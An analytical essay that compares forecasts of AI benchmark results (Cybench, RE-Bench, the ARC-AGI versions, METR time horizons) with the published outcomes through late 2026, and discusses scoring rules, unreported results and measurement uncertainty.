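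The 82% outcome, from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, was a single-attempt average. The comparable starting score is therefore 35%, and 1.7 is the fairer ratio. The table shows how much scores depend on the number of attempts.

| Model | Tester | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four older models, December 2024 | US AISI | 30% | 35% |
| o1, December 2024 | US AISI | 35% | 45% |
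| Claude Sonnet 4.5, autumn 2025 | Anthropic | 60% | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Anthropic | 82% | at least 82% |

Anthropic ran 39 of the 40 tasks on Opus 4.5, leaving one out because of technical problems and lack of time. Cotra read the score as 32 tasks solved out of 39, although an average over repeated attempts needn't match a whole number of tasks. The omission hardly affects the error, since the score on all 40 tasks would have been between 80%, if Opus 4.5 had always failed the missing task, and 82.5%, if it had always solved it.

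Leaving out more tasks can change the score, though. Anthropic later reduced its set to 35 tasks. A web page of notes on its results, also titled *Cybench*, gives Opus 4.5 a score of 0.89 on those. If nothing else about the test changed, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in only about a fifth of its attempts at the four tasks Anthropic dropped. If a question had resolved on the smaller set, its error would have been +27 points for the same model.

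The deadline also affected how accurate the forecast looked. Anthropic's best single-attempt score before Opus 4.5 was Sonnet 4.5's 60%, two points below the median forecast. If Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 in January 2026 and no other company had published a better result, the forecast could have looked almost perfect. Even then, it would have looked too low if the organisers had accepted Sonnet 4.5's 76.5% with ten attempts.

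Progress after the deadline suggests the high outcome wasn't a fluke. Claude Opus 4.6, available by February 2026, scored 1.00 on the 35 tasks with one attempt each, saturating that version of the benchmark.

### Why respondents expected less

Epoch AI's writer read some respondents' reasons for their Cybench forecasts and suggested two causes of the error. Some respondents had stressed the benchmark's difficulty but had not extrapolated its trend. Many had also expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that did well on a security benchmark would look dangerous and attract scrutiny.

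This is thin evidence. Only a few dozen of the 345 people who forecast the Cybench score explained their forecasts, and they may think differently from those who didn't. The writer offered the two causes as a guess and didn't count how many respondents gave each. Epoch AI did count the explanations for the survey's question about company revenue, and found that 22 of the 33 were too vague to show which revenue figure the respondent had in mind. The Cybench explanations may have been equally hard to interpret.

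Extrapolating the trend in Cybench scores would have given a fairly accurate forecast. The best single-attempt score rose from 17.5% in the original paper of August 2024 to 35% in December, or about 4.4 points a month. A straight line through those scores reaches about 87% at the end of 2025, five points above the outcome. However, two scores are a weak basis for a trend, and the testing had changed as well as the models. Zhang and colleagues stopped their agents after 15 steps, whereas US AISI allowed 100 messages and repaired some of the tasks. Extrapolation also isn't dependable across benchmarks, since respondents who reasoned from the recent rise in SWE-bench Verified scores forecast too much progress.

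The respondents who called Cybench hard were right, but difficulty alone isn't enough to predict how fast scores will rise. According to Zhang and colleagues, the tasks are spread roughly evenly over a scale on which each step doubles the fastest team's time. Those times range from two minutes to 25 hours, or between nine and ten doublings, so each doubling covers about four tasks, or ten percentage points. If models solved the tasks in order of difficulty, the forecast rise from 35% to 62% meant that the length of the longest task they could solve would double two or three times in a year. The actual rise meant four or five doublings. By this rough estimate, a task that takes a day is only a few doublings beyond one that takes two hours, although it sounds far out of reach.

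Anthropic publicized its progress rather than keeping it secret. In October 2025, its *Building AI for cyber defenders* reported that Sonnet 4.5 had scored 76.5% on 37 of the tasks with ten attempts, and that the figure had doubled in about six months. The company presented the result as good news for defenders. It said its researchers had worked on finding and fixing software weaknesses and had avoided improvements that clearly favour attackers.

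A high score also had fewer consequences for Anthropic than respondents may have thought. The company's safety policy sets no formal threshold for cybersecurity skills, so no Cybench result would have forced it to delay a release or add specific safeguards.

But not all companies reported Cybench scores. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues noted that nobody had publicly tested o3 on the benchmark. OpenAI had instead published results on its own collection of professional competition tasks, where o1 scored 23%, o3 58% and its research agent Deep Research 70%. In November, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) likewise reported results on security challenges that the company had developed with a partner, where the model solved 11 of the 12 hard ones.

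OpenAI and Google DeepMind were therefore open about their models' growing security skills, but their results could not settle the question. Respondents who doubted that companies would report high Cybench scores were partly right about individual companies, but they seem to have overlooked that one company's score is enough to set the record.

### How a RE-Bench average can exceed 1

METR created RE-Bench to track how well AI can do the work of AI researchers. Each of the seven tasks comes with working code, and the goal is to improve it as much as possible, for example by making a program run faster or a model more accurate. On each task, the starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1, so results measured in seconds, error rates or win rates share a common scale. The benchmark score is the average across the tasks.

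On one task, for instance, the starting program takes 300 seconds to train a model and the reference solution takes 94. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the model cut the time to 47 seconds, for a score well over 1. A few results like that can raise the average above 1 even if the system loses to the expert on most tasks. A system that scores 0.9 on five tasks and 1.7 on the other two averages 1.13.

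An average above 1 therefore doesn't mean that AI has overtaken experts in general. METR also had about 70 skilled engineers attempt the tasks. With eight hours, the median engineer scored 0.66 and one at the 90th percentile scored 1.22. The survey's median forecast of 1.1 meant that by the end of 2025, AI would beat most of these engineers but not the best.

AI may take the best of several attempts on RE-Bench, unlike on SWE-bench Verified or OSWorld. Choosing the best measured result gives AI no clear unfair advantage, because the engineers could measure their progress as they worked, for instance by timing their programs. The starting score of 0.60 was o1-preview's best of 16 two-hour attempts at each task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.61 with 128 half-hour attempts.

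### Testing the accuracy of the RE-Bench forecast

The RE-Bench forecast had a signed error of +0.03 and a gain ratio of 1.06, which makes it one of the two most accurate in the survey, along with the FrontierMath forecast. But the outcome of 1.13 is based on Gemini 3 Pro's results on only five of the seven tasks. Google DeepMind left out the task of training a small language model to answer questions and the task of building a system that solves programming problems, because both require internet access.

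The question covered all seven tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's scores on the five tasks totaled about 5.65, so its scores on the other two would have had to total about 2.05 for the average to be exactly 1.1. That is possible, but so are scores that would have made the forecast clearly too high or too low.

The average on the tasks Google DeepMind did run is also uncertain. Its November report has a chart of the scores, and the organisers may have estimated 1.13 from it, as they had with an earlier METR chart for OpenAI's o4-mini. In February 2026, Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro's average as 1.04, without explaining the difference. With that figure, the forecast would be slightly too high instead of slightly too low.

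The larger problem is that nobody had published RE-Bench scores for the strongest competitors. Epoch AI thought that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might well have beaten Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5's ability to do AI research, but with its own tasks. Google's next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 1.27 in February 2026, the same as the best of eight human attempts in METR's data. That score came too late to count, but it suggests that models were close to scoring well above 1.13 at the deadline.

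The table compares the forecast of 1.1 with several possible outcomes. The two seven-task scores are hypothetical.

| Measurement | Score | Signed error |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcome, five tasks | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| Google DeepMind's later figure for the same model | 1.04 | −0.06 |
| All seven tasks, if the missing two scored 0.5 each | 0.95 | −0.15 |
| All seven tasks, if the missing two scored 1.5 each | 1.24 | +0.14 |
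| Gemini 3.1 Pro, two months after the deadline | 1.27 | +0.17 |

Even the largest of these errors is fairly small compared with the forecast rise of 0.5. The respondents were roughly right about how fast AI would improve on such tasks, but the evidence isn't good enough to call their forecast accurate to within a few hundredths.

Some respondents also seem to have misunderstood the scale. The survey's background material gave an estimated maximum for each task, from 1.25 to 2.53, and several people forecast a score above the average of these, 1.82. Binksmith and colleagues put the limit at about 2.0 for someone with unlimited time, so a forecast slightly above 1.82 wasn't necessarily impossible. But Epoch AI suspected from the written explanations that these people hadn't considered the maximum at all. Their mistake probably had little effect on the median, because someone who forecast 2.5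 and then noticed the limit would most likely have changed the answer to something still above 1.1.

People who forecast 1.2 or more often argued that companies would work hard on tasks like these, and that reasoning models suit problems with quick, measurable feedback. Those who forecast less than 0.9 gave little explanation, and one called their own answer a naive guess. Those in between relied more on past rates of improvement, but extrapolated them in different ways.

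High forecasts did better on Cybench, and the AI Futures Project reports that its staff did particularly well on it compared with other respondents. It also reports that RE-Bench was the worst question for two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, because they expected too much progress. The staff's success on Cybench may therefore reflect general optimism about AI progress more than special insight into security tasks.

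### The effect of unreported scores

Both questions were about the best score AI would achieve, but the organisers could only use results that somebody had measured and published. Missing results can only make the recorded outcome too low, as happens when the strongest model goes untested.

This biases the comparison towards overprediction, so forecasts that were too low look less wrong and forecasts that were too high look worse. A forecast that appears exactly right may have been too low, which quite likely happened on RE-Bench. On Cybench, the 20-point underprediction would be larger if any company had a better score that it didn't publish. The effect should be small on SWE-bench Verified because most leading companies reported their scores, so missing results are a poor explanation for the overprediction there.

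Forecasters who allow for this may overcorrect. Someone who thinks AI will be able to score 80% on Cybench, but that companies will withhold their best results, might forecast 65%. If one company then publishes a score of 80%, the forecast is 15 points too low even though the person judged AI's ability correctly. The respondents who expected companies to withhold results may have made this mistake. If they did, their errors are weak evidence that they underestimated AI.

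Forecasters also had to consider who would run the test on the public copies of the RE-Bench question. In 2025, a trader on Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved* was fairly sure that agents capable of scoring above 0.8 already existed, but not that anyone would test them. On Metaculus' *What will be the best normalized score achieved* (2024), the estimate from 16 forecasters was 0.933, well below the survey's median. They may have expected slower progress or good results going unmeasured, and we can't tell which from the estimate alone.

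## ARC-AGI: forecasts on abstraction puzzles across three versions

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks on which general-purpose language models scored close to zero for years. Most people did fairly well on the puzzles, and programs built specially for them did much better than the language models. AI Digest's 2025 survey did not include ARC-AGI, so the forecasts here come from prediction sites, which are weaker evidence than a large survey. But the organisers have twice replaced the benchmark with a harder version, so readers can see whether forecasters learned from the previous one.

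### The puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids of coloured squares, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right.

In an invented example, a three-by-three grid is black except for a red square at the left end of the top row, and in its solution the whole top row is red. The rule could be to colour the top row, to use red, or to extend the square along its row. In a second pair, the grid has a blue square in the middle of the bottom row, and the whole bottom row is blue in the solution, so the rule is to extend the square along its row. If a new grid has a green square in the middle row, its solution has a green middle row. Real puzzles are harder, but they need no more outside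 knowledge than this. Each has its own rule, so memorised answers are of little use.

ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the same format but chose puzzles that resist brute force, in which a program tries huge numbers of candidate rules until one fits. People averaged about 2.3 minutes per puzzle. In May 2025, ARC Prize reported that the best AI models scored below 5%.

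ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to experiment. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% at launch.

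### Task sets and spending limits

ARC Prize divides its tasks into public, semi-private and private sets. Anyone can see the public tasks. The semi-private tasks are unpublished, but they pass through companies' servers when ARC Prize tests commercial models. ARC Prize uses the private tasks only to test programs that run offline. It ranked entries on the semi-private set during the 2025 contest, then chose the winners on the private set.

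The contest also limits spending on computing to $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents a task, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. Entrants can't call a commercial model over the internet, and they have to publish their code to win money. OpenAI or Google can therefore hold the record on ARC-AGI-2 with a model they can't enter in the contest.

Keeping test tasks secret doesn't remove every advantage from training. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's contest, argued that leading models still reason well only where their training covered the relevant knowledge, and that this had produced new forms of contamination. Four leading companies reported ARC-AGI scores in 2025, so they had reason to work on this kind of puzzle.

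### The first version and o3

On 16 December 2024, four days before OpenAI announced o3, traders in Manifold's market *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* put the probability at 49%. The Grand Prize required a score of 85% on the private set. About two weeks before the o3 announcement, ARC Prize had written that no one had beaten the benchmark in five months of its contest, and that this was strong evidence that "the solution does not yet exist".

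Then o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set within a $10,000 limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. Chollet called this a surprising jump, noting that the best GPT models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5% (Simon Willison's Weblog, 2024). OpenAI had trained o3 on the benchmark's public training puzzles.

AI reached 85% about a year before the traders' deadline, but not on the task set the prize required, and it used far more computing than the rules allowed and had no published code. Nobody claimed the Grand Prize in 2025, partly because ARC Prize moved the contest to ARC-AGI-2, which removed most of the incentive to finish the first version. The 49% forecast looks too high as a forecast of the prize, but too low as a forecast of whether any AI could score 85%.

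Two Metaculus questions with almost the same wording also had different outcomes. Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) drew four forecasters, whose median was July 2026 and whose combined forecast gave a 75% probability to a date after June 2025. It resolved on the day of OpenAI's announcement, more than 18 months before the median. Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* (2024) drew 19 forecasters and was still open in November 2025, with an estimate of June 2026. With so few forecasters, neither median is strong evidence of what informed observers expected, but the organisers' remarks suggest that o3 surprised people who knew the benchmark very well.

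### ARC-AGI-2 in 2025

Forecasts of the 2025 contest were good. The winning team scored 24.03% on the private set, for 20 cents a task. On Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, the crowd's final forecast gave a 54% chance to a score between 20% and 30%, 15% to a lower score and 31% to a higher one. In Metaculus' *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025), 124 forecasters gave a median of 24% for the top score in the public standings at the end of August. Giotto.ai led those standings at one point with 27.08%, on the semi-private tasks. In November, 78 traders in Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2026?* put the chance at 9%, and the prize went unclaimed.

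These forecasters could watch the standings for months, so their task was easier than predicting a year ahead. They also had to predict only the contest results, and commercial models improved much faster. In December, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% on ARC-AGI-2 at $15.72 a task, according to a post quoted on Manifold. That is more than twice the contest winner's score, at almost 80 times the cost.

The result of one Manifold question depended on which AI systems it counted. *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?* covered only the contest's winning entry, and in September traders gave a score of 50% or more a 16% chance. It resolved NO on 5 December. GPT-5.2 came out six days later, and a trader asked whether the question could be reopened. Another had earlier asked what commercial models had to do with it. If the question had covered every AI system, it would have resolved YES, and 16%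 would now look like a serious underestimate.

Whether a numerical forecast was too high or too low also depends on whether the contest's rules are applied. Someone who predicted a best score of 40% for the end of 2025 was 16 points too high under those rules and 14 points too low without them.

### ARC-AGI-2 in 2026

Early in 2026, traders in Manifold's market *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* bet on whether this would happen before April. One trader, apparently a bot, put the chance below 5%, because the record was about 54% and a rise of 36 points in six weeks would be the largest in the benchmark's history. Another trader replied that the 54% figure was outdated, since Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had just scored 84.6%. The market probability was still only 18% in late March, partly because the market's creator had ruled out scaffolds built specially for ARC-AGI.

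The largest group of forecasters predicted what the highest ARC-AGI-2 score would be before 2027, in the *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, which Metaculus ran with the blog Astral Codex Ten. By the middle of the year, the median of 755 forecasts was 96.5%. The record had been at least 84.6% since February, so the forecast covers only the last few points and isn't evidence of whether people foresaw the earlier rise.

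Manifold's market *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* gave a 45% chance in February 2025, before ARC-AGI-2 existed. It was at 55% that December and at 45% again in June 2026, with 83 traders. One trader who bet against it called the gap between the contest's best score of 24% and the required 85% enormous.

The foundation announced the results on 4 December 2026. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private set and that three other teams also passed 85%. The rules had changed by then. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* states that the Grand Prize goes to the best written account of a solution and that a score of 85% earns a separate bonus. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen also won the Grand Prize, so the Manifold question should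 resolve as YES on either reading.

A 45% forecast of something that happens is only a mild miss, but the reasoning behind the NO bets was further off. Those bettors extrapolated from the contest's own past results, as the successful forecasts of 2025 had, and the winning score then rose by 67 points in a year. Commercial models had solved most of the puzzles in February, which showed that current methods could do it, and contest entrants matched them within ten months on a tiny budget.

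### ARC-AGI-3

An agent's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions it takes compared with people who are new to the game. Traders noted that the penalty is quadratic, so taking twice as many actions as the human baseline earns about a quarter of the credit. At first the baseline on each level was the second-best human result, and playing better than that earned nothing extra. One trader finished a game in 469 actions, fewer than the baseline total of 577, but scored 76.6% because they did badly on a couple of levels.

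In April 2026 ARC Prize changed the ARC-AGI-3 baseline to the median human player and let a very good result on one level make up for a weak result on another. It estimated that these changes added about half a point to scores. The creator of the Manifold market *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* was annoyed because people had already traded on the old rules, but adopted the new rules because there was no way to recover scores under the old ones.

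After the change, the 26 traders in that market put the chance of a 50% score at 15% before July 2026 and 52% before January 2027. In May, traders in a market listed beside Manifold's *[ACX 2026] What percent of the top 5 human average score* put the chance of a 25% score by the end of the year at 64%. On 1 May, the 75 traders in Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* put the chance at 16%.

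By July the best verified score on the semi-private games was still only 7.78%, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Then on 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with the standard scaffold, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With a scaffold that preserves the model's own reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, Astra scored 99.9%. Other models show similar gaps, according to Faisal's figures and ARC Prize's:

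| Model | Standard scaffold | Scaffold that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The best score with the standard scaffold is 81.2%, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

Scores have therefore passed the 25% and 50% thresholds with either scaffold. ARC Prize listed Astra's 62.7% result, which cost about $26,000, even though a note on its leaderboard limits entries to systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

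Whether AI has matched the human baseline depends on which scaffolds count. A model qualifies if the benchmark's creators judge that it scores at or above the baseline. ARC Prize wrote that Astra had surpassed the baseline in efficiency, using fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100%. If those results count, as the question's wording suggests, the 16% forecast was much too low. If only the standard scaffold counts, no model has matched the baseline, and the forecast may still turn out well on 31 December.

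Each scaffold is defensible. The standard one treats every company's model alike, but OpenAI objected that it made models forget what they had done. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning, although no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support its point.

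The range of scores is even wider when public games are included. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on them by itself. It scored 95.35% inside a scaffold by Zeng and colleagues that makes the model write each game's rules as a program and check them against what happens. The developers ran that test themselves, rerunning weak games and keeping the better result. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a different system at 100% on the public games in late July, when the verified semi-private record was below 8%. Anyone forecasting "the best score on ARC-AGI-3" that month could have been off by 90 points by having the wrong leaderboard in mind.

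### Whether forecasters started afresh

It took about five years for a general-purpose model to score well above 50% on the first version. On ARC-AGI-2, a model reached 50% in less than nine months, from March to December 2025. At the same pace, the first 50% score on ARC-AGI-3 would have come in mid-December 2026. Manifold's traders put the chance of a 50% score by the end of that month at 52%, almost exactly what someone who expected ARC-AGI-2's pace to repeat would forecast.

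The forecasters evidently expected AI to progress as fast on ARC-AGI-3 as it had on ARC-AGI-2, even though every model had scored below 1% on the new version. AI was faster than that, taking a little over five months. The 16% chance they gave to human-level scores fits the same expectation. AI had taken about 11 months to reach 85% on ARC-AGI-2, so a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 within nine months would have seemed unlikely.

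This inference rests on small markets, and the traders may have reached their figures another way. One trader predicted in the spring that AI would soon complete the games but take too many actions, and expected a score between 4% and 25% by the end of the year. Judging by the July results, that was a sensible guess. Astra then scored above that range with the standard scaffold, partly by becoming more efficient. It needed fewer actions at its highest reasoning setting than at the medium one, and the whole run cost little more than half as much.

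## Task length and composite scores: forecasts for the end of 2026

ARC Prize has replaced its puzzles twice since 2024, and AI systems have scored close to the maximum on most of the tests in the 2025 survey. Scores on a test that will soon be saturated can't help forecast AI progress several years ahead. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can forecast benchmark scores for the AI systems of 2027 or 2035, because nobody has built tests hard enough to challenge them.

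Forecasters have turned to two measures that don't depend on a single test. METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take humans. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale. With less than four weeks left in 2026, the published figures have reached or nearly reached most of the end-of-year forecasts for both measures. These comparisons are provisional, and some forecasts may be impossible to score properly because METR changed its tasks during the year.

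### How METR turns test results into hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take on tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time:

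chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h were four hours and b were 1, the model would have a 20% chance on a 16-hour task and an 80% chance on a one-hour task, so its 80% horizon would be one hour. If b were 2/3 instead, the 50% horizon would still be four hours, but the 80% horizon would be 30 minutes. Converting a forecast of one horizon into the other therefore requires knowing b.

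A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, and AI agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. The human times are for people new to the project, who need longer than someone who already knows the code. The success rate at a given length is an average across tasks, and a model can do much better or worse on a particular one. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

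Forecasters usually describe growth in time horizons by how long they take to double. This works best if each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount, as METR's curve assumes. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It held fairly well for most task lengths, but in the range from 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The forecasts for the end of 2026 concern tasks of several hours or more, where each doubling adds a more consistent amount of difficulty.

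### The AI Digest survey and the doubling time

AI Digest's 2026 survey collected forecasts of the time-horizon doubling time in 2026, the highest ECI score and the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score. The AI Futures Project announced the survey while it was still open, so the announcement includes no respondent count or medians. Without those figures, the best available comparison is with the trends respondents could see in January.

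METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, which is growth of about 3.6 times a year. Some people suspected that recent growth was faster. METR strengthened the case on 29 January, four days after the survey closed, when it released new estimates based on 228 tasks instead of 170. From these estimates, *METR Time Horizons* (2026) put current growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a sizeable share of their computing for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models.

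On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. That is also tenfold growth a year, so the predicted slowdown has not yet appeared.

A survey respondent who extended the 196-day trend would have forecast a doubling time of about 6.4 months. On this question, a forecast that is too high underestimates progress. This one would have been too high by less than three months, but it implies that the horizon would grow 3.6-fold in a year, when it actually grew tenfold.

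The official outcome could differ from 3.6 months, partly because METR's trend may not cover exactly the calendar year. The organisers also accept a new set of tasks only if its difficulty is comparable to that of the old set, and they might not accept METR's November tasks because METR deliberately made them harder.

### LEAP's eighth wave

In the eighth wave of its LEAP survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The institute also asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more.

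| Group | Median for end of 2026 | Doubling time this implies | Median year for eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months | 2037 |

The implied doubling times assume steady growth from 1.5 hours on 20 April to each median on 31 December. Experts and superforecasters in effect expected growth close to the long-run trend, although the recent pace was about twice as fast.

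On 8 May, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The record had passed the public's year-end forecast before the survey closed, and was 18 minutes short of the experts' forecast and 24 minutes short of the superforecasters'. Less than three weeks after the survey opened, AI had made 84% of the progress that the median expert expected by New Year.

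The o3 announcement was a similar surprise during the 2025 survey, but two thirds of respondents answered after it. Mythos Preview's result came three days before LEAP's deadline, so most panellists probably answered without knowing about it.

The 80% time horizon has very probably passed the experts' median too. That required a further rise of only 10%, which takes about two weeks if horizons double every 3.6 months and less than a month at the long-run rate. But METR's list did not confirm this as of August, when Mythos Preview was still the last entry. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours doesn't confirm it either, because it is for a 50% success rate. The measurements so far confirm that the public underpredicted and that the other two groups' medians were at most 24 minutes too high.

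The longer-range forecasts look much more cautious. If the record were 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and 8 hours in 2030, horizons would take between two and a half and more than three years to double. If the record had doubled every 3.6 months from Mythos Preview's result, it would have reached eight hours in early October 2026. The two medians may not reflect any single expert's views, and some panellists may have expected METR to run out of suitable tasks. But it is hard to find a reason in the existing data for such a sharp slowdown.

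### Cotra's forecasts of the 50% horizon

Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts for 2025 had been too high on most benchmarks, published her predictions for 2026 on 14 January. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest 50% horizon, at 4 hours 49 minutes. Cotra expected the record to reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She gave a 20% chance that it would be less than 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be more than about 40, though she thought METR might be unable to measure a horizon that long.

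Seven weeks later, Cotra thought her forecast of 24 hours was much too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that she had started from the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and gone a little higher in case growth had sped up. Then Opus 4.6 came out, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. It solved 14 of METR's 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, at least some of the time. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress. She guessed that the true horizon at the end of the year would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

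On METR's published numbers, the January forecast has been much more accurate than the March one. The November figure of up to 27 hours is three hours above the 24 forecast in January but less than a third of the 100 forecast in March. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the record will be about 35 hours at the end of December, which is inside the range she gave in January. But the January forecast was about the old tasks, and a post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, still described it as clearly too conservative in August.

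The March guess was a reasonable extrapolation. At the growth rate METR now reports, a horizon of 12 hours would reach about 82 hours in ten months. The November horizon was much shorter, even though METR didn't find that growth had slowed, possibly because the new tasks give lower figures for the same model or because the starting figure was too high. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Starting from 5.3 hours, the same growth gives about 36 hours after ten months, which is roughly what the horizon is on course to reach, given the November figure.

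Cotra also doubted that a horizon of several hundred hours would mean much. A programmer fixing a bug has to keep the whole problem in mind, so dividing an hour of that work among several people would only slow it down. A month-long project usually consists of smaller jobs that different people can do at the same time. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour jobs, some might manage the project while others did the smaller jobs, and together they could make progress on projects of almost any length.

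She thought this probably wouldn't work completely, because dividing a six-month project so precisely that nobody needs to understand the whole could itself take two months. One of her colleagues suggested measuring a task by how long a large team would need to finish it. A project that takes one person a year would then count as a much shorter task if a team could split it up. A forecast of 100 hours would need a different number on this scale, which would make the old forecasts even harder to check.

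### Too few long tasks

METR can place the 50% point accurately only if it has plenty of tasks that the model usually completes and plenty that it usually fails. By February 2026 it had too few of the harder tasks, which is why the upper end of Opus 4.6's interval was more than 12 times the lower end. On 8 May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was already above that limit.

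With so few hard tasks, small decisions in the analysis also have large effects. METR had made a mistake with regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. A 20% cut would move the 27-hour figure from above Cotra's January forecast to below it.

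The human times are another source of error. METR treats the average time of the people who finished a task as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in those times. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because people who give up would mostly have needed longer than those who finish. If METR's human times were all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of 27 hours could then be anything from about 12 to 62 hours.

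Doubling times are much more stable. They changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because an error that doubles every horizon leaves the growth rate unchanged. That is a good reason to ask for a doubling time, as AI Digest did, instead of a number of hours. The reanalysis couldn't test one exception. If METR tended to hire stronger people for the harder tasks, their times would be too short by a margin that grew with difficulty, and the doubling time would also be wrong.

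METR's November update added much longer tasks, which makes a figure of 27 hours more credible than it would have been in May but makes direct comparison with older figures misleading. The rise from Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes to 27 hours within a year is about 5.5-fold, while METR's own trend gives a tenfold rise. A doubling time for 2026 calculated from the two published figures would be between four and five months, which would imply slower progress than METR found.

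The 27-hour figure also applies only to tasks whose answers can be checked. Models did worse on some tasks METR tried that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

METR says that its published results are not a complete record of the most capable models, and earlier in 2026 it had no figure for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. An evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, so if a company releases a stronger model in the second half of December, METR may not have a result by the deadline.

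### The Epoch Capabilities Index

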